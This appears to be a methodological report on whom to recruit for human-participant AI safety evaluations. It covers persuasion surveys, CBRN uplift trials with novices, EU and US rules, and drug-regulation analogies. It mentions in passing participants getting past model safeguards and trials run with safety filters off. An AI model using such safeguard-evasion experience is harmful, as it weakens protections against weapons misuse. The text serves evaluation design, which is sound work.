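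Some exclusion rules can remove people for their response style rather than for carelessness. Mõttus and colleagues dropped anyone who gave the middle answer for at least 26 of the 30 fictional people. This excluded only four participants, but a stricter version could remove many sincere people in a country where midpoint answers are common. Evaluators can limit this problem by testing the checks in each language, reporting how many people of each age and level of schooling failed, and repeating the analysis with everyone included.

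### Should everyone get the same questions?

Tahaei and colleagues raise a more basic objection to international surveys about AI. They argue that a uniform questionnaire, even when carefully translated, reflects the assumptions of the people who wrote it and takes questions out of the setting where people would normally think about them. For instance, a question about whether AI is "fair" may make people think of a loan application in one country and a welfare office in another. Of the 44 papers they reviewed that included public surveys on AI, 38 reported no testing of the materials before data collection, and 11 had no author affiliated with an institution in the countries studied. Their own pilot survey was only in English, which they acknowledge excluded people by design.

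The argument for asking everyone the same questions is that answers can't be compared otherwise. If Kenyans answer a question about mobile-money fraud and Germans answer one about tax advice, a difference in trust could come from the subject alone. Tahaei and colleagues accept that standard questions aid comparison, but they leave open how much local meaning those questions lose. They also ask at what point adapting a survey to each culture makes the results impossible to compare.

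In safety evaluations, the objection applies most strongly to broad questions about attitudes. It applies less to a test of whether people act on a wrong dose of a common medicine, because the dose is dangerous whatever they understand by "trust". Even then, people in one country may normally ask a pharmacist before taking anything, so a test that leaves out the pharmacist would exaggerate the danger. Local researchers could identify such omissions before the study starts. The evaluator could then run the identical test everywhere to show how people respond to the same mistake. A second version in each country, with the usual safeguards included, would show how often the mistake would harm people in practice.

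## Who should be recruited when the danger is misuse?

A persuasive or unreliable chatbot can harm anyone who uses it, so the public is a sensible target population for tests of those risks. Uplift studies measure whether an AI system would help someone make or use a weapon. Hardly any member of the public would try this, so a national probability sample would consist almost entirely of people whose skill at it doesn't matter. The target population is the few people who might try, and evaluators cannot list them, recruit them or survey their traits. They also cannot reweight another sample to match this group, because nobody knows its make-up.

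Participants in an uplift study stand in for possible attackers. The evaluator describes an attacker, such as a lone novice with little money, and recruits harmless people who resemble that person in the traits most likely to affect success, mainly skill, resources, persistence and experience with AI. Resources are the easiest to imitate, because the evaluator can supply a laboratory or set an imaginary budget. Persistence is probably the hardest, because a paid volunteer can quit at any time. These experiments also cannot show whether AI would lead more people to attempt an attack, because the evaluator tells every participant to try.

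### Three studies of novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events, excluding anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that stood in for dangerous ones. A random half could use the internet and leading chatbots with their safety filters off, while the others had only the internet.

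Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices at a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people from outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) answered biology questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, with STEM backgrounds and some programming experience, took on longer coding problems, usually one each, either with AI or without it.

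*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes the third study, which Amazon researchers ran with Nemesys Insights. Participants wrote attack plans, and each of the 527 "red teams" was one person. Some used the model from the start, and others had only a search engine. A third group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

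| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Amazon's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, of whom 81% were undergraduates | 10 non-STEM, 47 STEM | 527, most with some relevant coursework |
| Time | Up to 156 hours | Up to 13 hours per task | One or two days |
| Pay | Hourly, plus a completion bonus | $28 or $50 an hour | Not reported |
| Experience with AI | Four hours' training for everyone | Some had tested models before | Similar mix in each group |
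| Result with AI | 5.2% completed the main tasks | Over 17% accuracy | Material uplift in one of four domains |
| Result without AI | 6.6% completed them | About 5% accuracy | |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half.

Recruitment alone does not explain the different results, because the type of task also matters. A chatbot can answer a written question for a novice, but it cannot do lab work. The first two studies also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger models now exist. Their results are therefore out of date as estimates of current risk, but they still show how the choice of participants can raise or lower measured uplift.

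### Students, pay and dropout

Students can often spare half of every weekday for a summer, as the Boston trial required, but they may also be unusually able. Hong and colleagues gave 127 participants a reasoning test at the end of the trial, and the average score was about 115. The test's norm is 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so the average participant did better than about 84% of people. Growing cells was the only task with enough successes to analyse, and participants who scored one standard deviation higher in reasoning had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at it.

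The trial's success rates are therefore probably higher than novices of ordinary ability would achieve. The gain from AI may also be larger than theirs would be, at least in percentage points. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it. This is a gain of about 14 points, or an odds ratio of about 1.8, although the difference could be due to chance. In a group where only 5% would succeed without AI, the same odds ratio would mean that about 9% succeed with it, a gain of 4 points.

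Hong and colleagues found no sign that reasoning, biology experience or experience with AI changed the effect of AI on this task, but the trial was too small to rule out such influences. The estimated odds ratio for the effect of AI was 43% lower for each additional standard deviation of prior experience with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 72% lower to 16% higher. A trial that recruited only experienced AI users could therefore have found much less uplift on this task, or slightly more.

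Participants who drop out are less like a determined attacker than those who stay. In the Boston trial, 25 people quit or missed too many sessions. Among the 128 who stayed, 79.7% succeeded at growing cells with AI and 62.5% without it, a gap of 17 points, compared with 14 when dropouts are included. The two groups lost almost the same number of people (13 with AI and 12 without), which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may have left each group. An evaluator concerned about persistent attackers should report the gap both with and without dropouts.

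Hourly pay could raise or lower measured uplift. Most of Zhang and colleagues' non-STEM participants were in-person staff who got no bonus for right answers. The researchers saw this as a safeguard against cheating, since the staff had little to gain from secretly using a chatbot. But it also gave people without AI little reason to keep searching once they got stuck, while people with AI could submit a model's answer with little effort. That would overstate how much AI helps someone who badly wants to succeed. Low motivation could also reduce uplift if it discouraged people from questioning the model or trying another one.

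### Experience with AI

A model can't help people much unless they know how to use it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices working with them, so the novices were not getting the best available answers. More skilful users might have shown more uplift. But some participants already had experience in testing models and writing prompts, which may have helped them get past safeguards. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of finding this difficult. Novices who had never tested a model might find it harder.

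Training can bring inexperienced participants closer to a practised user. Hong and colleagues trained all participants before assigning them to groups, so the training could not give the AI group extra knowledge of the task. It covered features such as image analysis, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Four hours of training may be too little for a participant standing in for an attacker who has used chatbots every day for years. The researchers accept that their study may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve, and warn against treating the result as a worst case.

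Amazon's researchers tried to give each group a similar mix of people with more and less AI experience. This makes the comparison between groups fairer, but the average could still understate what an experienced attacker would gain.

### Excluding people with too much skill or too little

In three of Amazon's four domains, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field. The researchers excluded more skilled people partly because they thought existing expertise would be mistaken for uplift and inflate the effect. But comparison with the control group already accounts for existing expertise, and skilled people with less to learn from the model would shrink the effect. Including them would inflate the study's separate measure of how likely AI-assisted plans were to succeed, because that measure does not subtract the control group's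 results.

Skilled people might also gain more from AI than novices do. As Hong and colleagues point out, people who know a subject can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. Someone halfway through a degree or with a year of laboratory work may be close to succeeding alone, so a little help could be enough. The policy reason for studying novices is stronger than the statistical one, since many companies ask specifically in their safety frameworks whether a model gives dangerous abilities to people who lack them. A result for novices answers that question but doesn't measure the risk from skilled users.

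Amazon's researchers excluded people with no relevant education because such people could not turn a model's instructions into action. But a better model might supply the background they lack, so the exclusion assumes part of what the evaluation should test. Zhang and colleagues' ten non-STEM participants, who included people with degrees in film, English and creative writing, did much better with AI on most of the written tests. They did no laboratory work in the study, and a lack of training may matter more there. Ten people are also too few to show how much non-scientists in general would gain, however many questions each answered.

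The entry rules complicate comparisons within Amazon's study as well. The researchers assigned people to the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear group according to their coursework, with no minimum amount of coursework for the nuclear group. They found material uplift only in the radiological domain and concluded that uplift depends on the domain. It might also depend partly on the participants, because each group had different training. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by taking some people who qualify for several domains and randomly assigning each person to one of them.

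### The average and the best few

A sample can give the right average effect and still be misleading, because one successful attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. In a hypothetical test, 100 participants write plans that experts score from 0 to 100, and only a plan scoring above 80 would work. Model X raises everyone's score by 5 points, which brings the best plans to 65, so none would work. Model Y raises the five best participants from 60 to 90 and helps nobody else, so the average rises by only 1.5 points but five plans would work.

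| | Without AI | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 40 | 45 | 41.5 |
| Score of the five best | 60 | 65 | 90 |
| Plans that would work | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Model X's average effect is more than three times Model Y's, but only Model Y makes anyone capable of causing harm. Amazon's test for material uplift compares group averages and requires a statistically significant rise of at least 10% of the scale. Model Y's average gain of 1.5 points would be far below that threshold.

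Comparing the best performer in each group is a poor alternative because one person's score depends heavily on luck and larger groups tend to have higher top scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 people will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. It is better to decide in advance what counts as success and compare how many people reach it. Zhang and colleagues show scores for the top half of performers alongside the averages, which is a step in this direction, but half of a sample is far more than the best few.

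Hong and colleagues used completion of the main tasks as their primary outcome, but only four people with AI and five without it succeeded. They had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. When success is rare, evaluators need large samples to detect a difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5%, they would need about 280 people in each group, nearly four times as many as in Boston.

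Persistence can turn a small chance into a large one. If someone has a probability s of succeeding at each attempt and a probability q of giving up after each failure,

chance of eventual success = s / (s + q − sq)

With both probabilities at 1%, the attacker has about a 50% chance of eventually succeeding. If AI doubles the chance of success per attempt to 2%, the chance of eventually succeeding rises to 67%. A study in which everyone tried once would record an uplift of one percentage point, but this attacker's uplift is 17 points.

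*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a pilot run by Los Alamos researchers, suggests a rule of thumb: if an attacker has a probability q of giving up, the AI group should have about 1/q members. A 1% chance of giving up therefore calls for 100 people, so that the study can detect a success that happens about 1% of the time. However, 100 people would have only a 63% chance of producing even one such success, and it would take about 300 to reach 95%.

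Both the formula and the rule of thumb treat repeated attempts by one person like single attempts by many people. That is reasonable if people fail through bad luck, but someone who cannot understand the task may do no better on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Allowing several attempts would show which explanation is closer to the truth. In the Los Alamos pilot, one of five people without AI and three of five with it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three without AI and four with it. The groups were tiny and experts helped people who got stuck, but the narrower gap shows how the number of attempts can affect measured uplift.

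### Can any sample represent people nobody can recruit?

The Los Alamos researchers think it is "probably impossible" to draw participants from a truly representative population, but they do not see this as a reason to abandon uplift studies. They think the purpose is to learn how AI helps people and where it fails them, rather than to give a single yes-or-no answer about risk. They would record as much about each participant as ethics rules allow and describe what is unusual about groups such as students. They also welcome varied samples, though these need to be larger.

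*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. Its main criteria cover benchmarks, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. The appendix calls for samples that represent the most relevant users. Since evaluators cannot recruit terrorists, they have to make assumptions about which traits matter. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to explain what "novice" meant in practice, how participants were recruited and how a convenience sample may have affected the results.

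Neither position expects a random sample of attackers, and both want a detailed description of the participants. They differ more over what conclusions a study can support. Companies use uplift results to make decisions. Amazon's researchers, for example, report that the company added safeguards and retested the model after the radiological result. An evaluator who informs such a decision has to make some claim about people outside the study, so describing the participants is not enough.

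STREAM's approach is more useful for that purpose, as long as "representative" means matching a stated description of an attacker. Experts can then debate whether the description is realistic. Because the description may still be wrong, an evaluator could test several kinds of stand-in, such as patient beginners, experienced AI users and people with some laboratory training, and base the decision on the group with the most worrying result. With small groups, that result may be partly luck, so the evaluator should repeat the test with new people from the same group.

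### Company staff and people with security clearance

Developers have practical reasons to use their own employees. Staff can test an unreleased model immediately and have already agreed to keep secrets. Speed matters because in-depth studies often do not fit commercial release cycles (METR, 2026). People with security clearance can work on sensitive tasks that would be irresponsible to give to strangers.

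McCaslin and colleagues warn that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, while people with clearance may know far more about the subject. Skill with AI would tend to raise measured uplift. Subject knowledge could lower it by leaving less to learn, or raise it by helping people spot a model's mistakes. Participants who work together may also help one another, which spoils a test of what one person can do alone and can give the control group indirect help from AI.

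A cleared biologist on staff could reasonably represent a trained scientist who turns to misuse, but not a beginner. The ten Los Alamos participants had no experience of laboratory biology, but as employees of a national laboratory they may have been unusually comfortable with technical work. None of the three larger studies compared staff with outsiders. A developer could make this comparison by giving both groups a harmless version of the task, with and without AI. If the uplift were similar in both groups, staff-only tests of later models would be easier to defend.

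### Does nationality matter?

An attacker could live anywhere a model is available. Language, education and access to equipment vary between countries, though nationality itself does not affect laboratory skills. The Boston trial required participants to know enough English to follow technical and safety instructions. That was a sensible precaution in a laboratory, but the results do not cover people who would have to work in another language.

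People who cannot read English might gain either more or less from AI than fluent English readers. Suppose that 10% of fluent readers succeed at a task using the internet alone, compared with 2% of people who cannot read the English sources. If a chatbot that translates and explains those sources raises the rates to 15% and 10%, the second group gains 8 points and the first gains 5, though the second group is still less likely to succeed. The second group's gain could disappear if the model makes more mistakes in their language. The model's safeguards may also be weaker in that language, and a trial with the safety filters off could not detect this.

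Access to training could have similarly mixed effects. Someone with no nearby university course or experienced colleague has more to gain from a chatbot, but may also lack equipment and supplies. The Boston participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and half came from biological fields, so their results are of little use for judging what a person with neither advantage could do.

None of the three larger studies tested whether any of this changes uplift. Amazon's researchers recorded participants' citizenship but do not break down results by it. Relying on people with security clearance would make the gap worse, because governments mostly grant clearance to their own citizens.

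Evaluators could start at home by recruiting bilingual people in one city and randomly assigning both the language they work in and whether they have AI for a harmless written task. This would separate the effect of language from differences in schooling or wealth, although bilingual people could still draw on what they had learned in English. Testing the effect of access to training would require participants in several places. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, lists standardised task libraries among the emerging solutions to problems with uplift studies. With shared tasks, teams in different countries could run the same experiment on local novices, including people who had never taken a college course in English.

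## What do AI rules and medical regulators require of participant samples?

AI laws rarely specify whom developers should recruit for a human-participant evaluation. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because it prohibits systems that affect people in certain ways, and an experiment may be the only way to detect those effects. Medical regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since companies often test a drug in one country and want to sell it in another.

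### The average person and the vulnerable group

Two prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act cover manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 quote both in full and explain how authorities should apply them.

| | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Anyone | People vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation |
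| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits the vulnerability |
| Effect on behaviour | Material distortion, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Material distortion |
| Harm | Significant, and either caused or reasonably likely | The same |

Breaking either prohibition can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Neither prohibition mentions testing or participants, but authorities have to decide whose behaviour to consider, and that decision affects which experiments would count as useful evidence.

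Under the guidelines, authorities assessing manipulation should consider an "average" individual within the group that the system targets. The idea comes from EU consumer law, which describes the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and cautious, taking social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. Authorities use their own judgement about how a typical person would react, though the Commission has advised them to draw on behavioural research. The Commission notes that this is not a statistical test, so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of consumers would have been misled.

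The effect on an average individual can therefore differ from the average effect in an experiment. Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of harmful financial choices by 2 percentage points among 90% of its users and by 20 points among the other 10%, who are over 75. The average effect is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points, which matches neither group's increase. An authority that considered a typical user would probably look at the 2-point increase and might call the influence minor, while one that considered older users would look at the 20-point increase.

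A sample that mirrors the population is an inefficient way to measure the second figure. If 10% of older people make a harmful choice without the chatbot and 30% do so with it, an experiment needs about 120 older people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A sample with the population's mix of ages would need 1,200 people to include that many. An evaluator concerned about exploitation would therefore do better to recruit older people directly.

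Children are the hardest group to cover because Prolific and similar platforms accept only adults. The guidelines count everyone under 18 as a child and describe children as particularly likely to become attached to AI systems. By contrast, the Commission does not treat loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, so exploiting it falls outside Article 5(1)(b), though it may still count as manipulation under Article 5(1)(a). This matters for AI companions, whose users may include many lonely people of working age.

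Authorities may also consider specific individuals if the average person is a poor guide, for instance because a system tailors its manipulation to each user. A system can breach the rule before any harm occurs if it can distort behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, judged partly by existing scientific knowledge and methods. A convenience sample could therefore help an authority prove a breach, but a developer could not use one to clear a system for a protected group the sample left out.

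Such experiments are lawful. The guidelines explicitly permit research into how people respond to AI-driven deception. The Act does not cover testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, outside a laboratory or simulation. Article 60 allows real-world tests of certain high-risk systems, but generally requires participants' informed consent and appropriate protection for those who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The Act does not require developers to include vulnerable people in experiments.

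For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires test data to be sufficiently representative and to reflect the geographical and behavioural setting in which people will use the system. The Act sets no similar requirement for the people who take part in an evaluation.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that developers may show compliance in other ways and that the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

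Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they develop scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world and then analyse it, partly through model evaluations. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition implies two target populations. A national sample would suit the general population, but no crowdsourcing platform could supply enough ministers or judges to represent high-stakes decision-makers.

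The Code lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and simulations among the methods a developer may use. It does not require any experiment with people, even to evaluate manipulation, and sets no minimum sample size or list of countries. It calls for external validity, meaning that results should hold outside the test environment. A developer who tested a model only on British adults would have trouble claiming that the results hold across the EU, but the Code does not specify how much evidence would be enough.

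The closest the Code comes to a rule on participants is its requirement on elicitation, the techniques evaluators use to get the best performance out of a model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirement, which is that elicitation match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. The examples are technical, such as giving a model more computing time or better tools. An evaluator could reasonably apply the same principle to participants' experience with AI, but the Code does not require this.

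Signatories also have to appoint independent external evaluators. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists two exemptions, for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply and for a developer who cannot find a qualified evaluator. Independence would make it harder for a developer to choose a flattering sample. But an independent evaluator with a small budget may also recruit on Prolific, which the Code would allow.

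CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation, so more detail may follow.

### The United States

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that access other systems in unintended ways. That list omits persuasion and over-reliance, and none of the four layers concerns human participants.

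Each company has since agreed to hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor checking biological controls could ask who took part in an uplift study, but would have no agreed standard for judging the answer.

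Three bills before Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them by who would test models and who could block a release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations. The comparison mentions no rules on participants. Neither does *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), which describes the audits, risk assessments and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act's first version. Legislation has been slow, and in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

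Existing federal testing focuses on what models can do by themselves. An executive order of June 2026 directed agencies led by the National Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, also has voluntary agreements for access to new models before release, as the accounting firm EY notes. This access would let the centre run experiments with people but does not require it to.

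California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their provisions under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which is a rule about participant samples. California's law could still regulate samples indirectly, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company whose framework promised to test novices from several countries would be legally bound to do so. The law concerns catastrophes such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, so it is relevant to uplift studies but hardly to studies of political persuasion.

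NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) has the clearest statement about participants of any of these texts. One of its recommended outcomes is that evaluations involving human subjects "are representative of the relevant population". This rightly starts from the target population, but the framework does not define "representative". A company could therefore follow the recommendation with a sample that matched the census on age and sex but included almost nobody new to AI.

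### Britain, Singapore and India

The British government's 2023 white paper on AI left regulation to existing regulators and gave them five broad principles, including safety and fairness, but no rule on participants. Government researchers have had to make their own choices about whom to recruit. For example, staff of the UK's AI Security Institute helped run the large British persuasion experiments on Prolific.

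Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI encourages independent testing but likewise sets no requirements for participant samples. But in late 2024 the government organised a challenge in which participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in language models, in English and their own languages. The participants judged the models' output, so the exercise did not measure how the models affected them. It does show that a regulator can organise recruitment in several countries at once.

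India's AI Governance Guidelines, issued in November 2025, recommend a framework for assessing risks specific to India, based on evidence of actual harm, but do not tell developers to test systems on Indian participants. An experiment comparing the same system's effects in India and elsewhere would be a natural source of such evidence, because DeepMind's published results do not establish the size of the effect in India.

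### Foreign drug trials

A federal rule, 21 CFR 314.106, allows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug tested only abroad. The data must apply to the US population and US medical practice. Investigators of recognised competence must have run the trials, and the FDA must be able to confirm that the data are reliable, with site inspections if necessary. The agency applies the rule flexibly and encourages companies to consult it before they seek approval.

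The words "medical practice" matter as much as "population". A foreign trial could enrol patients exactly like American ones and still be of little use if, for instance, it compared the new drug with a treatment that American doctors had abandoned.

Regulators and drug companies agree on more detailed guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guideline E5, from 1998, covers cases where a company has good trials from one region and wants approval in another. E5 divides the reasons results might differ between regions into intrinsic factors, such as genes, body weight and age, and extrinsic ones, such as diet, medical practice and how reliably patients take their pills. The next step under E5 is to assess how sensitive the drug is likely to be to these factors. A drug is more likely to be sensitive if a small change in dose has a large effect, or if the body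 breaks it down with an enzyme that varies between populations.

If the drug seems insensitive to ethnic factors and the two regions practise medicine similarly, the company may not need a new trial. Otherwise, the regulator can ask for a bridging study, a smaller study that tests whether the foreign results apply in the new region. It might only measure, for example, the drug's effect on blood pressure at several doses. Regulators are more likely to want a full controlled trial if they doubt the dose, if medical practice differs or if doctors in the region have no experience with that class of drug.

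ICH's 2017 guideline E17 covers trials that recruit in several regions from the start under one protocol. The main result combines data from all regions, and the researchers plan in advance how to check whether the effect is consistent across them. E17 discourages regulators from demanding a statistically significant result in every region, because each region would then effectively need its own trial.

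One of the approaches it describes gives each region enough participants to show that its effect preserves a certain fraction of the overall one. Japanese regulators had suggested a numerical version in 2007: if the true effect is the same everywhere, there should be at least an 80% chance that the Japanese estimate is more than half the overall estimate. The share of participants this requires is

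smallest share = 1 / (0.75 + (0.59 × d)²)

where d is the true effect divided by the standard error of the overall result. For a persuasion experiment with two equal groups, a 3-point effect and a standard deviation of 15 points, the results are:

| Participants in all countries | d | Share needed from one country | People needed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 3.2 | 22% | About 240 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3% | About 280 |

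A few hundred people per country would therefore satisfy the criterion, even in a very large experiment. But the check is weak, because in the larger experiment a country where the chatbot had no effect would still pass about one time in five. The criterion is also designed to detect a drug that works less well in Japan, whereas a safety evaluator mainly fears a chatbot that does more harm in some countries than in others. A country where the chatbot moved people by 6 points, twice as much as elsewhere, would pass almost every time. An evaluator would instead have to set an upper limit on each country's effect, which usually takes more people.

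### Sintilimab

Innovent Biologics and Eli Lilly applied for US approval of sintilimab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer, based on a trial run entirely in China. The trial, ORIENT-11, randomly assigned 397 people with a common type of advanced lung cancer to chemotherapy with either sintilimab or a placebo. The disease typically took 8.9 months to worsen with sintilimab and 5.0 months without it. On 10 February 2022, the FDA's cancer drug advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should have to run further trials to show that the result applied to American patients and medical practice.

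The companies had a reasonable case. The trial was randomised and blinded, so there was little doubt that the drug had worked in the people who took it. Similar drugs had helped Asian and non-Asian patients about equally, so sintilimab was unlikely to fail in Americans. In E5's terms, it looked fairly insensitive to ethnic factors. Lilly had also promised to undercut its rivals' prices, which are very high in the United States, although the FDA does not consider price when it decides on approval.

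The FDA objected that ORIENT-11, a trial run in one country, could not represent the diversity of American patients. Participants were also more likely than American patients to be men and to have never smoked. The FDA's other objections concerned the trial's design, not the participants' nationality. When the trial began, the FDA had already approved a similar drug, pembrolizumab, with chemotherapy for the same disease, and that combination had been shown to prolong life. ORIENT-11 compared sintilimab with chemotherapy alone, so it could not show whether sintilimab was as good as what American doctors already prescribed. Its main outcome was the time until the disease worsened, rather than survival, and the companies had not consulted the FDA about the design.

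In March 2022 the agency declined to approve the drug. It recommended a trial in several regions to compare sintilimab plus chemotherapy with the standard treatment and measure survival.

The comparison with pembrolizumab seems the strongest of these objections, because it would have applied even if every patient had been American. The objection about diversity is weaker on its own, given the evidence from similar drugs. A later decision is consistent with this. In October 2023 the FDA approved toripalimab, another drug of this class, for cancer of the upper throat, based on trials in mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore. The agency had approved no immune drug for that cancer, so American patients had much more to gain, and the cancer is rare in the United States, so a large local trial would have been difficult.

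AI evaluators face the same problem when choosing a comparison group. An uplift study may compare people who have a new model with people who have only the internet. In a country where everyone already has free access to a slightly older chatbot, the control group lacks a tool that people would otherwise use, and recruiting a more representative sample would not fix that.

### Usability tests

Medical devices are a closer parallel, because their safety often depends on what users understand and do. In 2016 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to watch people use the finished device, or a simulation of it, and to record mistakes that could cause harm. Participants should represent the intended users, with at least 15 from each distinct group, such as nurses and patients.

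In the guidance, the FDA also asks for participants who live in the United States, because people elsewhere may be used to different clinical practices and units of measurement, and may understand labels and training differently because of their language. The FDA considers exceptions case by case if the manufacturer can justify them. The manufacturer's employees should not take part, except in rare cases where they are the only users. Applied to AI, this rule would exclude the staff-only tests that developers sometimes run on unreleased models.

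Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not to measure how common they are. If 10% of users would misread a dose, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 participants does so (1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.79). For a mistake that 1% of users make, the chance is only 14%. Repeating such a small test in each country could reveal that a chatbot's warning makes no sense in one language, but not whether the rate of over-reliance there is 20% or 40%.

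### Diversity action plans

In the United States, a law enacted in December 2022 requires companies to submit diversity action plans for most late-stage drug trials and many device studies. Each plan must set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, and explain how the company will meet them. The company chooses the goals, which are not quotas.

The duty to submit plans covers only studies that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance. The agency issued a draft in June 2024, removed it from its website in January 2025 after President Trump's orders against diversity programmes, and restored it the next month under a court order. It then missed the June 2025 deadline for the final version. Until it publishes that version, companies do not have to submit plans, although the statute is still in force. AI regulators who leave the details of a sampling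 rule to later guidance risk the same outcome.

### How far does the medical analogy hold?

The medical reasoning carries over well to AI. In both fields, an effect may depend on who takes part and on the setting, and a regulator can ask which differences are plausible before demanding new evidence. E5's checklist of sensitive drugs has counterparts in AI evaluation. For example, the result of a persuasion test probably depends more on the country if people there know less about the subject or if the model makes more mistakes in their language. A bridging study would then be a small experiment in the second country with the same model and instructions.

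The most obvious difference is speed. The first patients joined ORIENT-11 in August 2018, and the FDA issued its decision in March 2022. AI developers replace their models within months, so a bridging study on that schedule would describe a model that had already been replaced. Regulators could adopt E5's idea that a familiar class of drug needs less new evidence, and accept one bridging study for several similar models. But it is harder to tell which models are similar, since Lin and colleagues greatly reduced their AI's effect just by changing its instructions.

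A pill also has the same chemical composition in Boston and Warsaw, whereas a chatbot writes different sentences in English and Polish and adapts them to each user. Nearly all the factors that matter for persuasion are extrinsic, and they change quickly. In five years, a liver enzyme will be as common in Poland as it is now, but a candidate few voters know today may be president. A bridging study on one election could therefore be a poor guide to the next one in the same country.

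The two systems also differ in who bears the consequences of missing evidence. Innovent and Lilly could not sell sintilimab in the United States until they had satisfied the FDA. An AI developer can usually release a model without testing it on anyone in the countries where people will use it. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release in the United States, but this would improve participant samples only if the regulator asked who had taken part.

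## Which sampling frames should regulators require?

A regulator has to choose a target population before it can say whom a developer must recruit. For example, an imagined chatbot that advises people on saving and borrowing has 40 million users: 20 million in India, 12 million in Brazil, 2 million in the United Kingdom and 6 million elsewhere. The developer tests it on British members of Prolific. In the control group, 20% choose an obviously bad loan, compared with 22% of those who talk to the chatbot, so the treatment effect is 2 percentage points.

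The British figure happens to be correct for Britain. But the true effect is 4 points in India, 5 in Brazil and 3 elsewhere, and it is 12 points among people in any country who have never borrowed before. If the regulator wants to act on any effect above 3 points, its decision depends on whom it means to protect:

| Target population | Effect (percentage points) | Above 3? |
|---|---|---|
| UK residents | 2 | No |
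| The chatbot's actual users | About 4 | Yes |
| Everyone affected | Users' losses plus those of their families | Probably |
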